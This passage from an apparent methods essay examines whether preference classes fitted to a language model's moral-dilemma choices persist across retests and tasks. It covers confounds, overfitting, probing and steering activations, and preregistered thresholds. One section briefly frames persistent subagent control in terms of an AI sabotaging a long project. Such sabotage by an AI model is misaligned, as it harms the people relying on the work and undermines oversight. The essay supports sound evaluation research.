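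An experimenter could have a language model choose between invented beings in the same format as the rescue dilemmas. If the opening prompts divide into the same groups as before, the classes are probably response habits. The invented words should change between dilemmas, because a familiar sentence can give a made-up word a meaning. When Arias and colleagues replaced "intelligence" with "gavagai" in another questionnaire, 81% of respondents read some meaning into the word.

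### Consistent mistakes

A false belief can be as stable as a preference, such as DeepSeek-R1's ranking of Denver as third among US cities. In the hospital cases, the language model may give the last bed to younger patients because it assumes they are more likely to survive. If the experimenter states that both patients have the same chance of survival and this preference class disappears, it reflected a belief about survival. If the class remains, that belief does not explain it.

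The language model may also misread the question. In the moral task they used, Chawla and colleagues always asked which person should be sacrificed. If the model sometimes answered as if asked whom to save, those answers would form a component with roughly the opposite utilities, which could reappear at every retest with the same question. Asking both whom to sacrifice and whom to save would reveal this, because a real preference for protecting children should lead to opposite answers to the two questions.

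### Too many fitted classes

A slightly wrong formula for the choices within each class can produce extra classes, and a confident estimate of the number of classes is poor evidence that this hasn't happened. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* shows that the estimate can look settled for any given amount of data, yet keep rising as the data grow. If the analyst sets a maximum, the estimate typically ends up there.

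A class that reappears at a retest may still be the product of a wrong formula, since the formula will probably be wrong in the same way both times. The analyst can fit the model to a quarter, half and then all of the units to see whether the number of classes keeps rising. But a small real class may also be detectable only in the full data set, so it is more informative to change the formula, for example by allowing variation within classes, and check whether the class is still there.

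The class should also improve predictions of new choices. In Fehr and colleagues' study, each added cluster up to the third described people's choices much better, and further clusters helped only slightly. A fourth and fifth cluster hardly changed the predictions, because almost everyone stayed in the original three.

### When a class only seems to have changed

Four problems can make a persistent class look unstable:

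| Problem | What the analyst sees | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error | Many units seem to change class | Classify each unit twice on the same occasion and correct for the error rate |
| Changed scale | All profiles move towards or away from 50% | Let the scale differ between occasions and test preferences separately |
| Poor matching | One class seems to vanish and another to appear | Match all the classes at once, by profile |
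| Too few choices per session | Profiles and shares both seem to move | Collect more choices, on different dilemmas |

The last problem can be severe. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) illustrates that two choices per unit are not enough to identify two classes. For example, two equal classes with profiles of 0.9 and 0.1 give each pair of choices the same probability as a 60% class with a profile of about 0.83 and a 40% class with a profile of about 0.01. If one fit returned the first solution and the next returned the second, the profiles and shares would appear to have changed. A third choice would distinguish the solutions, because all three choices would be A in 36.5% of sessions under the first and 33.9% under the second.

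Variation within classes also makes membership harder to follow. Green (2014) found in *Latent class analysis was accurate but sensitive in data simulations* that latent class analysis recovered simulated classes very well until this variation became considerably larger. Zhang and Martinez found that the gap between class profiles mattered most. The posterior membership probabilities ranked a true member above a non-member 96% of the time when the gap was above 0.8, 70% of the time when it was between 0.2 and 0.5, and no better than chance when it was below 0.2. Changes of membership between classes that close are mostly measurement error.

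Repeating the same question is a poor way to get more choices. If ρ is the correlation between two answers about the same item, then N answers are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. On the half of their data that used a balanced benchmark, Zhang and Martinez found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten answers were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. At a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.25. Ten different dilemmas are therefore likely to reveal much more about a prompt's class than ten answers to one dilemma.

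### Does a subagent have to stay in control?

Suppose the analyst rules out all these explanations and finds that the profiles stay the same while the members keep changing. People could still disagree about whether this is evidence against a subagent.

One view is that a subagent has to stay in control from one task to the next, because an agent pursues its aims over time. On this view, an agent can't carry out a plan if its preferences determine only one answer before others take over, so frequent switching between classes counts against treating a class as a subagent. If a language model with two equal classes draws a new class for every choice, the class behind the first of ten choices has only a 1 in 512 chance of determining all of the other nine. If the model switches class after 10% of choices, the chance is 39%.

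Another view is that subagents may take turns. A political party that loses an election still exists, and may return to office with the same programme. Chawla and colleagues describe something similar, a "parliament of thoughts". They suggest that a language model contains many perspectives because it learned from millions of authors with incompatible values and from the feedback of many annotators. Their mixture assumes the fastest possible turn-taking, which they did not test. If subagents can take turns, a change in membership is evidence only against lasting control. A change in the profile, other than a change of scale, is evidence against the class itself, because the profile identifies the class.

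The turn-taking view is harder to refute because it is compatible with any amount of movement between classes, so its defenders should accept a strict test of the profiles. The same orderings should reappear with new dilemmas, and a mixture of them should predict choices better than a single utility function with correlated or unequal noise. Finding only one class would not rule out subagents, because Lee and colleagues' subagents combine their utilities and would also look like one class.

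Much of the disagreement arises because people want to predict different things. Sabotaging a long project takes many consistent choices, so a person worried about sabotage needs to know whether the same class keeps determining the system's choices. A user who asks for advice once receives a single sampled answer, as Chawla and colleagues point out. The profiles and shares are enough to tell how often such users get advice based on a minority set of values. Reporting the results for profiles and membership separately serves both purposes, and the verdict then doesn't depend on a definition of "subagent".

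### What activations and interventions could add

Persona directions need not correspond to preference classes. To look for the classes directly, an experimenter could train a simple classifier to predict a session's class from the activations just before a rescue choice, then test it on hospital cases. Success would suggest that the two tasks share an internal state. However, the classifier might only be detecting the opening prompt, so the experimenter should check that it can tell classes apart among sessions that share a prompt.

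Changing the activations would provide stronger evidence. Suppose adding a certain direction to them makes the language model save the child more often. If the direction controls class membership, adding a moderate amount should put more sessions in the child-first class, but the probability of saving the child in each session should still be either 0.8 or 0.3. If it controls a continuous trait, adding a moderate amount should shift that probability a little in every session. Choices on which the classes already agree should hardly change, and adding a random direction of the same size should have neither effect.

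Even a clearly successful intervention on the model's activations would show only that the experimenter can put the model into a class, since the model may never enter that state by itself. A failed intervention would also be weak evidence against the class, because the experimenter may have chosen the wrong direction. Activations can help explain a class found in choices, but a retest is still needed to show whether the class persists.

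### A decision table

The table uses three results. The profile is stable if the matched class has the same preferences, apart from scale. Membership is stable if most units stay together from one occasion to the next, after correction for error and chance. Even if the profile has changed, the membership test shows whether the same units form a group. Prediction across tasks succeeds if a unit's choices in one task improve predictions of its choices in another on the same occasion, with controls for copying and for a shared prompt.

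| Profile stable? | Membership stable? | Predicts across tasks? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A persistent class, and the best evidence for lasting control |
| Yes | Yes | No | A persistent class limited to one kind of decision; evidence against control across tasks |
| Yes | No | Yes | A recurring class that carries over between tasks but does not keep its members; compatible with turn-taking |
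| Yes | No | No | A recurring profile only; a unit's past class is no guide to its next choice |
| No | Yes | Yes | A lasting group of units with new preferences; the old class has not persisted |
| No | Yes | No | The same, but the group matters in only one kind of decision |
| No | No | Yes | A new class on the second occasion, which needs its own retest |
| No | No | No | No evidence of persistence; the first class has gone or was an accident of the data |

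These verdicts apply only after the analyst has ruled out the rival explanations. Even the result in the first row does not prove a subagent exists, because a single utility function that responds to the opening prompt could produce the same result.

### Criteria to fix before seeing the data

Each "yes" or "no" depends on a threshold, and an analyst who chooses thresholds after seeing the results can reach almost any row. These decisions should come first:

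- which units, dilemmas and occasions to use, and how to count refusals and unreadable answers
- how to choose the number of classes, and whether it must stay the same when each session contains twice as many choices
- the lowest correlation between profiles that counts as a match
- the largest change in a choice probability that counts as no change, such as five percentage points after allowing for scale
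- the lowest acceptable stability of membership, such as a corrected kappa of 0.5, which means that 75% of units stay if there are two equal classes
- the smallest useful prediction across tasks, such as half of what a fully persistent class would achieve (about 15 of the 29 points in the rescue and hospital example)
- which result of each control, such as reversing the options or correcting a false belief, would lead the analyst to reject the class

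The analyst also needs a third answer, "undecided", for results too imprecise to classify. With a hundred prompts and the same forty dilemmas on both occasions, the margin of error for a change in either rescue profile is about three percentage points. Under the five-point rule, an estimated change of one point would count as stable and a change of nine points as unstable. A change of four points would be undecided, because the true change could be anything from one to seven points. If undecided results counted as stable, small experiments would usually report stability because they rarely detect any change.

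Setting thresholds in advance is not enough if the experiment uses only one format. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* set its pass-or-fail rule for abstention in advance, but the verdict still depended on the order of the options. The plan should therefore require results from every order and set of labels, and state what the verdict will be if the results disagree.
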